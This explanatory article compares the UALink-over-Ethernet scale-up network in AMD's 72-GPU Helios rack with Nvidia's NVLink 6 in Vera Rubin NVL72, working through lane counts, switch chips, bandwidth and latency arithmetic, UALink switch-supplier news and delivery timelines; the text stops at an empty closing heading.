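# UALink over Ethernet in AMD's first Helios racks, compared with Nvidia's NVLink

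## How GPUs in one rack work together, and what the two racks contain

Helios is AMD's first rack-scale AI system. Each rack holds 72 MI455X GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in an AI model, and an internal network gives each GPU access to the memory of the other 71. Nvidia's competing rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs and connects them with NVLink, a link and switch of Nvidia's own design. AMD instead sends the traffic between its GPUs through Ethernet switches, chips of the kind that data centres buy for ordinary networking, and calls the scheme UALink over Ethernet, or UALoE. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware reported the use of Ethernet as a possible weakness of the AMD rack. Whether it is one depends on what data the GPUs send one another and how soon it must arrive.

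### Why one model needs many GPUs

A large language model consists mostly of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) says that one reason to split a model across GPUs is that the largest models increasingly exceed the memory of a single GPU. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An MI455X GPU has 432 GB of memory, so the weights alone need three GPUs. That memory must also hold the KV cache, a working record of the text so far, which grows with the length of each user's conversation.

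The other reason to split a model across GPUs is speed. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the GPUs must read the model's weights from memory. An MI455X reads up to 23.3 TB per second, so one GPU would take 43 milliseconds to read a terabyte of weights, if it could hold that much. With the weights spread evenly over 72 GPUs reading at the same time, it takes 0.6 milliseconds.

GPUs that share a model must exchange data, and the kind of traffic depends on how the software divides the work. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial result, and the GPUs must add up their partial results before the next step can start. Mixture-of-experts models contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Different GPUs can hold different experts, so each token's data travels to the GPUs with the right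 experts and the results travel back. In training, groups of GPUs often hold copies of the same model and work on different text. They then have to combine their corrections to the weights so that the copies stay the same.

A collective is a communication step in which many GPUs take part at once. Adding up partial results is an all-reduce, in which every GPU starts with its own array of numbers and ends with the element-by-element sum of all the arrays. If four GPUs hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the same position in their arrays, all four end with 10 there. Sending tokens to experts is an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends a different block of data to every other GPU.

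In a common all-reduce method, each GPU sends nearly twice as much data as its array holds, and receives as much. Suppose each of 72 GPUs holds an array of 720 megabytes (MB). The method cuts each array into 72 pieces of 10 MB and makes each GPU responsible for summing one piece across all 72 arrays. Each GPU sends the other 71 their pieces, which total 710 MB, then sends its finished sum to all 71, which is another 710 MB. In total, each GPU sends 1.42 GB and receives the same amount.

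### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. An MI455X can send 1.8 TB per second into the rack's network, so sending the 1.42 GB for the all-reduce above takes at least 0.8 milliseconds.

Latency is the delay in every transfer, regardless of size. The total transfer time is approximately the latency plus the size divided by the bandwidth. With an illustrative latency of one microsecond and a bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second, an 18-kilobyte message arrives after 1.01 microseconds, of which only 10 nanoseconds depend on the bandwidth. Halving the latency would save 500 nanoseconds, compared with 5 nanoseconds from doubling the bandwidth. The two terms are equal for a 1.8 MB message, so transfer time depends mostly on latency for much smaller messages and on bandwidth for much larger ones.

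Small delays also add up, because many exchanges have to happen one after another. A model with 60 layers and two all-reduces in each layer needs 120 all-reduces for every token. One extra microsecond on each adds 0.12 milliseconds, a fifth of the 0.6 milliseconds the 72 GPUs needed to read the weights.

A link sends and receives at the same time, so published bandwidth figures may count one direction or both. In these racks, each lane (a single serial connection) carries about 200 gigabits, or 25 GB, per second each way. An MI455X has 72 lanes for the network inside the rack, which gives 1.8 TB per second each way. ServeTheHome reports that per-direction figure in its coverage of AMD's talk at the 2026 Hot Chips conference. AMD adds the two directions in its white paper on the chip and reports 3.6 TB per second, but a GPU that is only sending data still gets 1.8. Most headline figures count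 both directions, including the 260 TB per second that AMD quotes for the whole rack.

### Why the slowest transfer matters

Transfers of the same size over the same route vary in how long they take, because one may wait in a queue behind other traffic or arrive damaged and have to be sent again. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest transfers, such as the slowest 1%. It can slow a collective even when the average delay is low, because a collective cannot finish until its last piece arrives.

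Two networks with the same bandwidth and average latency can perform quite differently on collectives, because even rare slow transfers can hold up GPUs. Suppose one transfer in a hundred is slow, and the slow ones occur independently. A GPU that waits for pieces from 71 others has a 51 per cent chance of encountering at least one slow transfer (1 − 0.99⁷¹). A full all-to-all in a 72-GPU rack consists of 72 × 71 = 5,112 transfers. Even if only one in 10,000 were slow, about 40 per cent of all-to-alls would contain one, and any GPU that needed the late data for its next step would sit idle until it arrived.

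### Scale-up and scale-out networks

The network inside the rack is called the scale-up network. Programs use it much like memory, because a GPU can load from or store to an address that belongs to another GPU. AMD describes Helios's 72 GPUs as sharing a single load/store domain.

Racks connect to one another through a scale-out network, where GPUs do not share memory. Instead, the GPUs pass messages or use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy blocks of data from one machine's memory to another's. Each MI455X can have up to three such cards, at 800 gigabits per second each. Three cards together carry 300 GB per second each way, a sixth of the same GPU's bandwidth on the scale-up network. The scale-up network is itself about 13 times slower than the GPU's own memory. Engineers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges, above all those of tensor and expert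 parallelism, inside one scale-up network. The number of GPUs in that network limits how widely they can spread a model without using the slower connections.

AMD's earlier servers, from the MI300X to the MI355X, connected eight GPUs in a direct mesh, with a link between every pair and no switch. AMD describes this layout for the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X. Each MI355X had seven links of 153 GB per second, counting both directions, or 1.07 TB per second in total. Running a model on more than eight GPUs meant sending part of its traffic over the scale-out network, where each MI355X had one network card of 400 gigabits per second.

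A direct mesh avoids sending data through a switch, but it splits each GPU's bandwidth into fixed shares. A GPU with data for only one neighbour can use just one of its seven direct links, a seventh of its total bandwidth. The design also doesn't scale to a rack, because a mesh of 72 GPUs would need 2,556 links in all, with 71 on each GPU, and each MI455X has only 36.

Helios uses a switched all-to-all network instead. A switch chip takes in data on many lanes and forwards each packet towards its destination. The rack has 12 switch chips, all Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ethernet chips. Every GPU has three links, of two lanes each, to every switch chip, so any GPU can reach any other through exactly one of them. Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026), in *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, describe this as single-hop communication across the entire rack, in a pod of 72 GPUs, compared with eight in the previous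 generation.

AMD's white paper gives three reasons for sending all traffic through switches. A single pair of GPUs can use the full bandwidth when a workload needs it. All routes are equally fast, so software can schedule work without considering where a GPU sits. Every connection also has the same protection against faults. But every transfer spends time inside a switch, so the choice of switch is important.

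Nvidia's rack has the same general layout. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* reports that the rack has 36 NVSwitch 6 chips, with every GPU connected to all of them. The two designs differ in the kind of switch and the form in which data passes through it.

### Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one AMD EPYC Venice CPU, and six switch trays, each with two switch chips. AMD calls it a reference design, not a product for sale. Other manufacturers build their own versions from it, and these may differ in detail. Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Some sources call it VR200 NVL72, and some from 2025 call it NVL144 because they counted the two dies (pieces of silicon) in each Rubin GPU separately.

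The memory figures below come from AMD's white paper and from the specifications that Nvidia publishes for its rack.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| Memory per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory per rack | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 1,700 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |

AMD's rack has 50% more memory than Nvidia's, and each of its GPUs reads its own memory about 20% faster. The trillion-parameter model from earlier needs at least three MI455X GPUs to hold its weights, compared with four Rubins. A model that fits on fewer GPUs can run with less communication between them, so the extra memory can also reduce network traffic.

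Older comparisons show a narrower gap between the two racks because they predate a cut to Nvidia's specifications. Amir (2026) reported the cut in late October 2026 in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. According to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, memory bandwidth per GPU fell from 22 to 19.2 TB per second, and NVLink bandwidth per GPU fell from 3.6 to 3 TB per second. StorageReview's comparison, published in July, uses the old NVLink figure and so lists both racks at 3.6 TB per second of scale-up bandwidth per GPU.

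### NVLink, UALink and UALoE

NVLink is Nvidia's proprietary scale-up link, and Vera Rubin NVL72 uses its sixth generation, NVLink 6. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, NVLink 6 connects the 72 GPUs so they behave as a single accelerator.

UALink, short for Ultra Accelerator Link, is an open standard for the same job. A consortium of AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Meta and others develops it and released the first version in 2025. Native UALink needs switch chips designed specifically for it. At the start of 2026, Tom's Hardware expected Helios to use native UALink if suppliers delivered such chips in the second half of the year (*AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X and MI455X AI accelerators*). Without them, UALink systems would have to use UALoE or layouts such as a mesh.

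UALoE keeps the loads and stores between GPUs but sends them in Ethernet frames, which an ordinary Ethernet switch can forward. ServeTheHome calls the same links IFoE, after Infinity Fabric, AMD's older name for its connections between chips.

The performance lost by using Ethernet can therefore mean the difference between UALoE and native UALink, or the difference between Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72. In the first comparison, the GPUs, their memory and their software stay the same, and only the switches and the packaging of the data change, so any loss is due to Ethernet. In the second, the memory, processors, software and number of switch chips change along with the network. Ethernet would then be one of several possible causes if Helios ran a model more slowly than Nvidia's rack, and native UALink might have been faster still even if Helios ran it more quickly.

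## What the published record says about the choice of Ethernet

There are two common explanations for AMD's use of Ethernet. One is that Ethernet is a stopgap because AMD wanted native UALink but no supplier had finished the switches. If so, a later version of Helios may use UALink switches instead of the Broadcom chips. The other is that AMD planned Helios around Ethernet because the switches already existed and customers knew how to run them. In that case, customers will use UALink over Ethernet for as long as they keep the racks.

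### From the UALink standard to the first racks

The companies behind UALink announced it in May 2024 and released version 1.0 of the specification early in 2025. The specification sets out how accelerators and switches must exchange data. Chip companies still had to design, manufacture and test switches that matched it. Early forecasts allowed little time for this. According to Converge Digest's *Marvell debuts custom UALink interconnect for rack scale AI systems*, the first deployments were due in late 2025 or early 2026, although suppliers were still testing whether their products worked together.

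In June 2025, just after AMD previewed its MI400 series, which includes the MI455X, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025). It forecast that the MI400 racks would use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 because UALink switches from the chip designers Marvell and Astera Labs would not be ready by late 2026. The forecast was a judgement about suppliers' schedules, made a year before AMD's partners exhibited Helios at Computex, and it was right about the Broadcom chips.

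AMD depended on those schedules because it does not make its own scale-up switch. Chen and colleagues thought this was because AMD lacked the engineers to build an equivalent of Nvidia's NVSwitch and did not want to compete with its partners by making every part of the system itself. Nvidia designs its GPUs and switches together and can release them together, whereas AMD has to wait for another company to finish the switches before it can release a rack.

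In December 2025 the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) announced a version of Helios with an Ethernet switch from Juniper, the networking company it had bought earlier that year. HPE developed the switch with Broadcom for UALink over Ethernet. So at least one large manufacturer had committed to Ethernet well before the first racks appeared in public.

Even so, some observers still thought native UALink was possible in January 2026, when AMD presented Helios at the CES trade show. Tom's Hardware's forecast at the time depended on four switch suppliers: Astera Labs, Auradine, Enfabrica and XConn. The site also remarked that UALoE was not quite how UALink was meant to work. But soon afterwards, its article *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* said that at least the first Helios machines would apparently use UALoE, which the site took to mean lower performance.

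### The Computex report of June 2026

Several of AMD's partners exhibited Helios at Computex, the computer trade show in Taipei, in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (4 June 2026) reported that all of these racks used UALoE and would become available later in the year. The article said that Helios supports both UALoE and UALink, and that systems with "true" UALink would also be available, but it gave no manufacturer, switch chip or date for those systems.

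Tom's Hardware wrote that AMD "likely" started with Ethernet because UALink switches were unfinished and still had to pass validation and qualification, the tests that large customers run before they install a part in quantity. This explanation is an inference, which Tom's Hardware did not attribute to AMD or a switch supplier. It agrees with what SemiAnalysis had forecast a year earlier and with what Astera Labs had since told investors.

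Tom's Hardware warned in its headline that the downsides of Ethernet could hamstring performance. The warning rests on a general argument that Ethernet, because it began as an all-purpose network, may bring more delay, more overhead and less predictable timing than a network designed for accelerators. Tom's Hardware had no measurements from a Helios rack to test this. Its wording had also become more cautious since the start of the year, and it now wrote that UALoE "may" limit performance in certain workloads, mainly those that depend heavily on the connection between GPUs.

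But it also noted that Ethernet could let AMD deliver racks sooner, because operators of large data centres already use Ethernet switch chips and cables and have tested them. It added that Helios and Nvidia's rack had the same specified total scale-up bandwidth, 260 TB per second. Nvidia cut its NVLink figure in October, which left Helios with the higher specified bandwidth.

The article compares Ethernet with dedicated scale-up networks in general, including both native UALink and NVLink. It has no figures for a Helios rack with native UALink, so it cannot show how much native switches would narrow any gap with Nvidia's rack.

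### Stopgap or deliberate design

AMD launched Helios at its Advancing AI event in July 2026. In the announcement, AMD (2026) presented UALoE as part of an open design. It described UALoE inside the rack and standard Ethernet between racks as ways for customers to build on open standards. It did not mention late switches or a future native-UALink version.

That silence is weak evidence against the stopgap explanation, because a company launching its most important product has good reason not to describe part of it as a substitute. The chip's design is better evidence. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the MI400 series would have 144 input and output lanes that could each carry several protocols. Each lane would run Infinity Fabric at 64 gigabits per second, UALink at 128, and Infinity Fabric over Ethernet at 212. The lanes could also carry PCI Express 6.0, the standard connection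 for network cards and storage.

Engineers have to settle circuits like these long before a chip goes into production, so by June 2025 at the latest, AMD was preparing to send GPU traffic over Ethernet. It had also given that mode the highest speed of any on the list. If Chen and colleagues had the rates right, a native-UALink rack with the same number of lanes would have carried about 40 per cent less data per second than the Ethernet version, though it might still have had lower latency. A comparison between UALoE and native UALink would then involve the speed of the lanes as well as the switches and the packaging of the data.

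The chip's support for Ethernet does not prove that AMD preferred it. AMD supported native UALink in the same lanes, and Chen and colleagues describe the arrangement as an attempt to cover every possibility. They warn that it carried considerable engineering risk, because the same circuits had to work correctly in every mode. AMD would have had less reason to take that risk if it had been certain of its switch supply.

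The two explanations are compatible. AMD seems to have planned for Ethernet early, and one reason was that native switches might not arrive in time. The evidence counts against the more damaging claim that AMD designed Helios for UALink and had to substitute Ethernet at the last minute. AMD's engineers had at least a year, and probably much longer, to make the chip and its Ethernet mode work well together.

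### Whether UALoE deserves the UALink name

Chen and colleagues also objected to the name. They wrote that AMD had called the same scheme Infinity Fabric over Ethernet (IFoE) before renaming it for marketing reasons, and that it was "not real UALink". More than a year later, ServeTheHome used the term IFoE in its coverage of AMD's own conference talk, which supports the claim that both names refer to the same links.

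The name UALink over Ethernet (UALoE) is partly justified. Chen and colleagues described the newest version of xGMI, the form of Infinity Fabric that connects separate chips, as roughly a superset of UALink. The requests GPUs send to read from or write to one another's memory may therefore be much the same in both. But the UALink standard also covers how a link packages those requests and delivers them reliably, and UALoE uses Ethernet for much of this. A switch built only for native UALink therefore could not forward UALoE's Ethernet frames.

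The difference matters most to customers who want to buy accelerators from one company and switches from another, an option that is part of the appeal of an open standard. UALoE does let them choose among Ethernet switches. But the UALink name does not guarantee that another company's UALink accelerator would work in the same network, or that a UALink switch could replace the Broadcom chips without other changes.

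Chen and colleagues rejected the UALink label for AMD's network, but they expected the MI400 racks to connect as many GPUs as Nvidia's and to compete with them on scale-up bandwidth.

### Native UALink switches in December 2026

Native UALink lost a major supplier in December 2026. *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 4 December 2026) reports that Marvell has abandoned its native UALink switches and will concentrate on UALoE and other Ethernet products for scale-up networks. Marvell's chief executive told analysts on an earnings call that "as they say in the networking business, Ethernet always wins".

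Converge Digest reported that Marvell would support both UALink and Ethernet, with a 115-terabit-per-second UALink switch due in the second half of 2026. That switch would have had enough capacity for Helios. Each of the rack's 12 switch chips has six lanes to each of 72 GPUs. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, that comes to 86.4 terabits per second in each direction.

Early in 2026 Marvell also agreed to buy XConn, one of the four suppliers that Tom's Hardware had named in January. Lightwave's *Marvell bolsters UALink switching portfolio with XConn Technologies deal* described the purchase as a way to expand Marvell's UALink switch team. XConn's products already in production were for other standards, PCI Express and CXL (which connects processors to additional memory). Marvell expected these products to bring in about $100 million in its 2028 financial year. Marvell's decision in December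 therefore ended UALink work at a company that had absorbed another possible supplier.

A shortage of money is an unlikely reason for the decision. EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026) reported on 1 December that Marvell's quarterly revenue had risen 51.9% in a year. Technical objections to UALink are also an unlikely reason, because a Marvell executive had praised it not long before. 张 (2026), in *AI基础设施撞上“墙”*, reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn on an interview with Dave Lazovsky, who runs Marvell's data-centre networking business. Lazovsky compared UALink to NVLink, because both let processors load from and store to one another's memory, and called it inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets.

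Lazovsky also said that about four companies account for more than 75% of the spending that suppliers like Marvell can compete for. By Lazovsky's account, some of Marvell's customers preferred Ethernet for their scale-up networks, others preferred UALink, and one was deploying a network entirely of its own design. This may explain the change, because with so few large buyers, a switch chip can lose most of its market when one or two of them choose something else. Shilov's headline refers to adopters dropping the technology, which fits that explanation.

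Astera Labs has kept to a later date. Its chief executive, Jitendra Mohan, told investors early in 2026 that the company would be ready for the first customer platforms to enter volume production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Mohan also called UALink the fastest fully open option for scale-up networks, with the lowest latency, but he gave no measurements, and Astera Labs intends to sell UALink products. The 2027 date is more informative, because a supplier gains nothing by announcing that its customers will have to wait.

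Liu's *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver* (2026) reported in June that Astera Labs expected its Scorpio switch chips to become its largest source of revenue by the end of the year, because of demand from scale-up networks. Those sales do not show that a UALink switch was ready, because Scorpio chips also serve PCI Express networks. In October the company announced Orion, a rack design that works with processors from different suppliers. ServerNews' *До 160 ускорителей PCIe* (2026) described it as connecting up to 160 PCI Express accelerators. Astera Labs evidently had a business in scale-up switches that did not depend on UALink.

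Auradine and Enfabrica were the remaining suppliers in the January forecast, and Upscale AI, a start-up that grew out of Auradine, is another candidate. The June report on Helios described UALink switches as unfinished and made no exception for any of these companies. A smaller supplier could still deliver a finished switch first, but it would then have to persuade the same few large buyers to test a new kind of switch from a company with a short record.

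Ethernet suppliers were gaining partners over the same months. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) reported in October that the network equipment maker Arista had published Ethernet designs for scale-up networks. Arista was working on integration with companies including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft. By the end of 2026, Ethernet in the scale-up network was no longer unique to Helios.

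### A native-UALink Helios and the MI500

A native-UALink Helios was promised in the June report, but AMD has not described such a product. The only scale-up network in AMD's launch announcement is UALoE. A native-UALink rack would need a switch that was unfinished in June, and one of the best-placed suppliers has since withdrawn.

Tom's Hardware doubted in June that the native UALink version of the rack would find many buyers even if it appeared. Large buyers of AI hardware rarely upgrade it after installation, so few owners of the first racks would swap their Ethernet switches for UALink ones, and most sales would have to come from new orders. AMD also plans to replace the MI455X in 2027 with the MI500 series, in a new rack with more GPUs, so the native version would have less than a year before its successor arrived.

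Buyers do not always lose interest in a rack once its successor is available, although that argument assumes they do. In 2025 Nvidia was still selling eight-GPU servers alongside its 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72. AMD launched the MI355X to compete with those smaller machines, and Chen and colleagues expected it to sell in meaningful volumes to customers with small and medium-sized models. A native-UALink Helios could likewise remain on sale beside the MI500. It might face harder competition from the UALoE version of the same rack, which customers would by then have tested and installed. They would need evidence of a clear gain to repeat that work with a new switch.

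Tom's Hardware noted that AMD could also put MI500 GPUs in a Helios rack and connect them with UALink over copper cables. AMD had not confirmed such a system. A delay to the MI500 would also give a native-UALink Helios more time.

Plans for the MI500 are known mostly from outside forecasts. In June 2025 Chen and colleagues expected AMD to release the MI500 UAL256 in late 2027, with 256 GPUs in one scale-up network, more than three times as many as Helios. They called the MI400 rack UALoE72, so the lack of "oE" in the later system's name suggests that they expected it to use native UALink. Tom's Hardware also expected more GPUs than Helios has, and thought that the network might need optical connections with UALink running over them.

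The reason for considering optics is the size of the network, because electrical signals weaken quickly in copper at these speeds, which limits how far apart the GPUs can be. In the interview 张 reported, Lazovsky argued that scale-up networks have to grow from 144 accelerators to about 576 and that copper cannot support that growth. A network of 256 GPUs falls between those sizes. If AMD moves to optics with the MI500, native UALink over copper may never have a large market in AMD's racks.

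Marvell's withdrawal also makes native UALink less certain for the MI500. To use it, AMD would need Astera Labs or a smaller supplier to deliver a switch for a network several times larger than the one in Helios. AMD could instead keep using UALoE, for which Broadcom already supplies switches and Marvell now plans to. The 2025 forecast predates Marvell's change of plan, so its label is weak evidence of what AMD will build.

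### The dispute over delivery dates

SemiAnalysis and AMD have disagreed publicly about when customers would get Helios in quantity. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of the year. It said manufacturing delays would push back mass production, and expected the first output from racks in commercial use only by the second quarter of 2027. Anush Elangovan, an AMD corporate vice president responsible for software, replied on X that the assessment was wrong and that Helios was "on target for 2H 2026".

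The statements by SemiAnalysis and Elangovan conflict less than their exchange suggests. SemiAnalysis also expected some production in the second half of 2026, and Elangovan did not specify how many racks AMD would ship by then. A few deliveries in late 2026, followed by large volumes in the spring, would let both claim they were right.

In its coverage of the exchange, Tom's Hardware asked whether UALink was to blame for the reported delay and said it did not know. The first racks contain no UALink switches, so late switches could not by themselves have delayed them. Using Ethernet should have removed one cause of delay, but problems with the GPUs or with assembling the rack could still have held AMD up.

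Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced in January that Vera Rubin was in production, and analysts at the investment bank Evercore thought the first shipments might come by the end of June, three to six months early. If AMD had waited until 2027 for native UALink, Nvidia would have gone longer without a direct competitor. For some customers, that wait could have been worse than a modest loss of network performance.

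AMD's July launch did not settle the dispute. In its announcement, AMD did not give the number of racks or dates for deliveries or volume production.

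## Bandwidth counted lane by lane

Helios has at least as much raw bandwidth over Ethernet as Nvidia's rack has over NVLink. Under Nvidia's original specification, both racks have 260 TB per second. Under the specification Nvidia has published since October 2026, Helios is 20 per cent ahead. Both comparisons are based on the number of lanes on each GPU multiplied by the speed of a lane, so readers can check them against a description of the hardware. The same calculation suggests that native UALink would have given the MI455X less bandwidth than Ethernet does, but it relies on a lane speed that comes from outside reporting and does not appear in AMD's documents on Helios.

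### From one lane to 260 TB per second

Only half of the MI455X's 144 lanes belong to the scale-up network. According to Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, the lanes sit on two identical dies with 72 lanes each. One die carries the UALoE links to the other GPUs. The second connects the GPU to its CPU and network cards. The calculation for the rack therefore starts from 72 lanes per GPU:

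- 72 lanes × 200 gigabits per second = 14.4 terabits per second, or 1.8 TB per second, in each direction
- 1.8 TB per second × 2 directions = 3.6 TB per second for each GPU
- 3.6 TB per second × 72 GPUs = 259.2 TB per second for the rack

AMD (2026) rounds this to 260 and calls it a peak theoretical figure. The total counts every byte twice, once when a GPU sends it and once when another GPU receives it. The 72 GPUs can therefore deliver at most 129.6 TB to one another per second, half the total.

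Shan and colleagues list the speed of a UALoE lane as 212 gigabits per second, slightly more than the 200 used in the calculation. The higher figure counts every bit the lane sends, including the line coding and error-correction data that Ethernet adds. That leaves about 200 gigabits per second for everything else. At 212 gigabits per second per lane, the rack total would be about 275 TB per second, so AMD's figure of 260 evidently excludes this overhead.

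### Twelve switch chips with lanes to spare

The six lanes from a GPU to each of the 12 Tomahawk 6 chips carry 1.2 terabits, or 150 GB, per second each way. Two GPUs can communicate through any one chip at that rate, but a transfer between them reaches the full 1.8 TB per second only if the sending GPU spreads it over all 12.

A Tomahawk 6 has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, or 102.4 terabits per second in total. Helios connects six lanes from each chip to each of its 72 GPUs, which uses 432 lanes and leaves 80 idle, about 16 per cent of the chip's lanes. Across the rack, 960 lanes are idle, almost as many as two chips have.

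The idle switch lanes do not slow the GPUs, because every GPU already uses all 72 of its scale-up lanes. But the buyer pays for switch capacity that the GPUs cannot use.

AMD could not have avoided this waste by fitting fewer Tomahawk chips. The 72 GPUs have 72 scale-up lanes each, or 5,184 in all. Eleven chips would have enough lanes in total, but each GPU's 72 lanes do not divide evenly among 11 chips. They do divide evenly among nine, but each chip would then need 576 lanes, eight for every GPU, and it has only 512. Twelve is the smallest number of chips that can give every GPU the same number of lanes to every chip.

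Nine switch chips with 576 lanes each could replace the 12 Tomahawks with no lanes left over. Each would have a capacity of 115.2 terabits per second, the size Shan and colleagues describe as ideal. They report that UALink switches of 115.2 and 57.6 terabits per second were on the way, but too late for this rack. Broadcom was the only independent supplier shipping a switch of around 100 terabits per second with 200-gigabit lanes, so AMD designed the network around Broadcom's chip.

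Switch makers and GPU makers also count bandwidth differently. Broadcom's figure for the Tomahawk covers one direction, while AMD's 260 TB per second covers both. The GPUs need 129.6 TB per second of switching in each direction. Twelve Tomahawks, at 102.4 terabits per second each, can supply 153.6 TB per second in each direction, which leaves 16 per cent of their capacity spare.

### NVLink 6 at its original and current speeds

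Nvidia's rack originally had the same total bandwidth, calculated in almost the same way. The original specification gave each Rubin GPU 3.6 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. For 72 GPUs, that comes to 259.2 TB per second, which Nvidia rounded to 260 in a blog post published before the cut.

According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), each Rubin GPU has 36 links of 400 gigabits per second each way, and each link consists of two 200-gigabit-per-second lanes. That makes 72 lanes per GPU, the same number at the same speed as an MI455X has for its scale-up network.

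Helios uses twice as many pairs of copper wires per lane as NVLink 6. A Helios lane needs one pair for sending and another for receiving, while NVLink 6 sends in both directions over the same pair at the same time. The two signals add together on the wire, so the receiver at each end subtracts a copy of its own outgoing signal to recover the one from the other end. With 72 lanes per GPU, Nvidia needs 72 pairs and AMD needs 144. For a whole rack, Nvidia needs 5,184 pairs and AMD needs 10,368.

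NVLink 6 has a nominal signalling rate of 224 gigabits per second in each direction over a pair of wires, of which about 200 carry data under the original specification. Chu and colleagues add the two directions together and give the speed as 448 gigabits per second per electrical lane, which makes NVLink 6 look more than twice as fast as AMD's 212.

Nvidia designed its switch chip for a rack of 72 GPUs. The chip's capacity of 28.8 terabits per second divides into exactly 400 gigabits per second for each GPU. Together, the rack's 36 chips can switch 1,036.8 terabits (129.6 TB) per second in each direction, the same capacity that Helios uses on its 12 larger chips.

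In October, Nvidia cut NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB per second per GPU, which lowered its total for the rack to 216 TB per second. PCWPlus calculates the reduction at 16.7 per cent. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), citing ServeTheHome, describes the new numbers as final, and TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Nvidia has commented officially on the change. Comparisons that use the old figure are therefore out of date, including those that favour AMD.

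| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72, original | Vera Rubin NVL72, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per GPU, one direction | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s |
| Per GPU, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Per rack, both directions | 259.2 TB/s | 259.2 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

Nvidia's specification gives only the totals, which could come from all 72 lanes running at about 167 gigabits per second or from 60 lanes running at 200. Either way, if the switch chips can still handle 28.8 terabits per second, a sixth of their capacity is now unused. Shan and colleagues wrote in July that Nvidia's switch wasted no bandwidth, which was true under the original specification. Under the current one, Nvidia's rack may have about the same share of unused switch capacity as AMD's.

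A large all-reduce over 720 MB arrays, in which each GPU sends 1.42 GB, would take at least 0.79 milliseconds on Helios and 0.95 milliseconds on Nvidia's rack. Nvidia's GPUs can sometimes send less data because the switches can do some of the adding. A comparison of lanes leaves out this capacity, which Chu and colleagues put at 3.6 trillion calculations per second for each NVLink 6 switch chip.

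### Native UALink at 128 gigabits per lane

Native UALink might have made Helios slower at moving large amounts of data. Shan and colleagues list the UALink speed of the MI455X's lanes as 128 gigabits per second, as Chen and colleagues did a year earlier. Both reports come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not independent sources for the figure.

Seventy-two lanes at 128 gigabits per second each carry 9.2 terabits, or 1.15 TB, per second in each direction, 36 per cent less than the 1.8 TB per second that UALoE provides. The loss is 40 per cent if 128 is compared with the full signalling rate of 212 gigabits per second. Which percentage applies depends on how much of the 128 gigabits UALink needs for its own coding and error correction. The rack total would be about 166 TB per second, below both the Ethernet version of Helios and Nvidia's current specification.

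AMD could hardly have made up the difference by using more lanes. Matching 1.8 TB per second would take 113 lanes at 128 gigabits per second each. According to Shan and colleagues, each network card uses another eight, so a GPU with three cards would have only seven of its 144 lanes left for the CPU.

The all-reduce that takes 0.79 milliseconds over UALoE would need at least 1.23 milliseconds over native UALink at this speed. Native UALink could still be faster for small transfers if its switches had lower latency. If they saved an illustrative 100 nanoseconds per transfer, native UALink would be faster only for transfers smaller than 320 kilobytes.

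AMD's documents neither confirm nor contradict the 128-gigabit figure. The July 2026 papers on Helios give the rack's total bandwidth and name UALoE as the scale-up network, and AMD describes the layout as a single switch hop between GPUs. The papers don't include lane speeds or any bandwidth for native UALink. The result is therefore an inference, which depends on SemiAnalysis having the lane speed right and on a native rack using the same 72 lanes.

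There are reasons to doubt the first assumption. The UALink consortium's first specification defines lanes of 200 gigabits per second, so the standard does not impose the lower speed. The planned switches also seem to be designed for the faster rate. Their capacity of 115.2 terabits per second is exactly eight lanes of 200 gigabits for each of 72 GPUs, whereas at 128 gigabits it would be 12.5 lanes per GPU, which is not a whole number. The MI455X already runs its lanes at the higher speed when it uses Ethernet. If its UALink lanes are limited to 128 gigabits, the limit comes from how AMD built that mode into the chip.

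SemiAnalysis may also have listed only the UALink mode that AMD uses for network cards. If the chip has a faster UALink mode, native UALink and UALoE would offer the same raw bandwidth, and the choice between them would depend on latency, overhead and the availability of switches. It is unclear how much bandwidth, if any, AMD gained by choosing Ethernet, but there is no sign that it lost any.

### What analysts concluded

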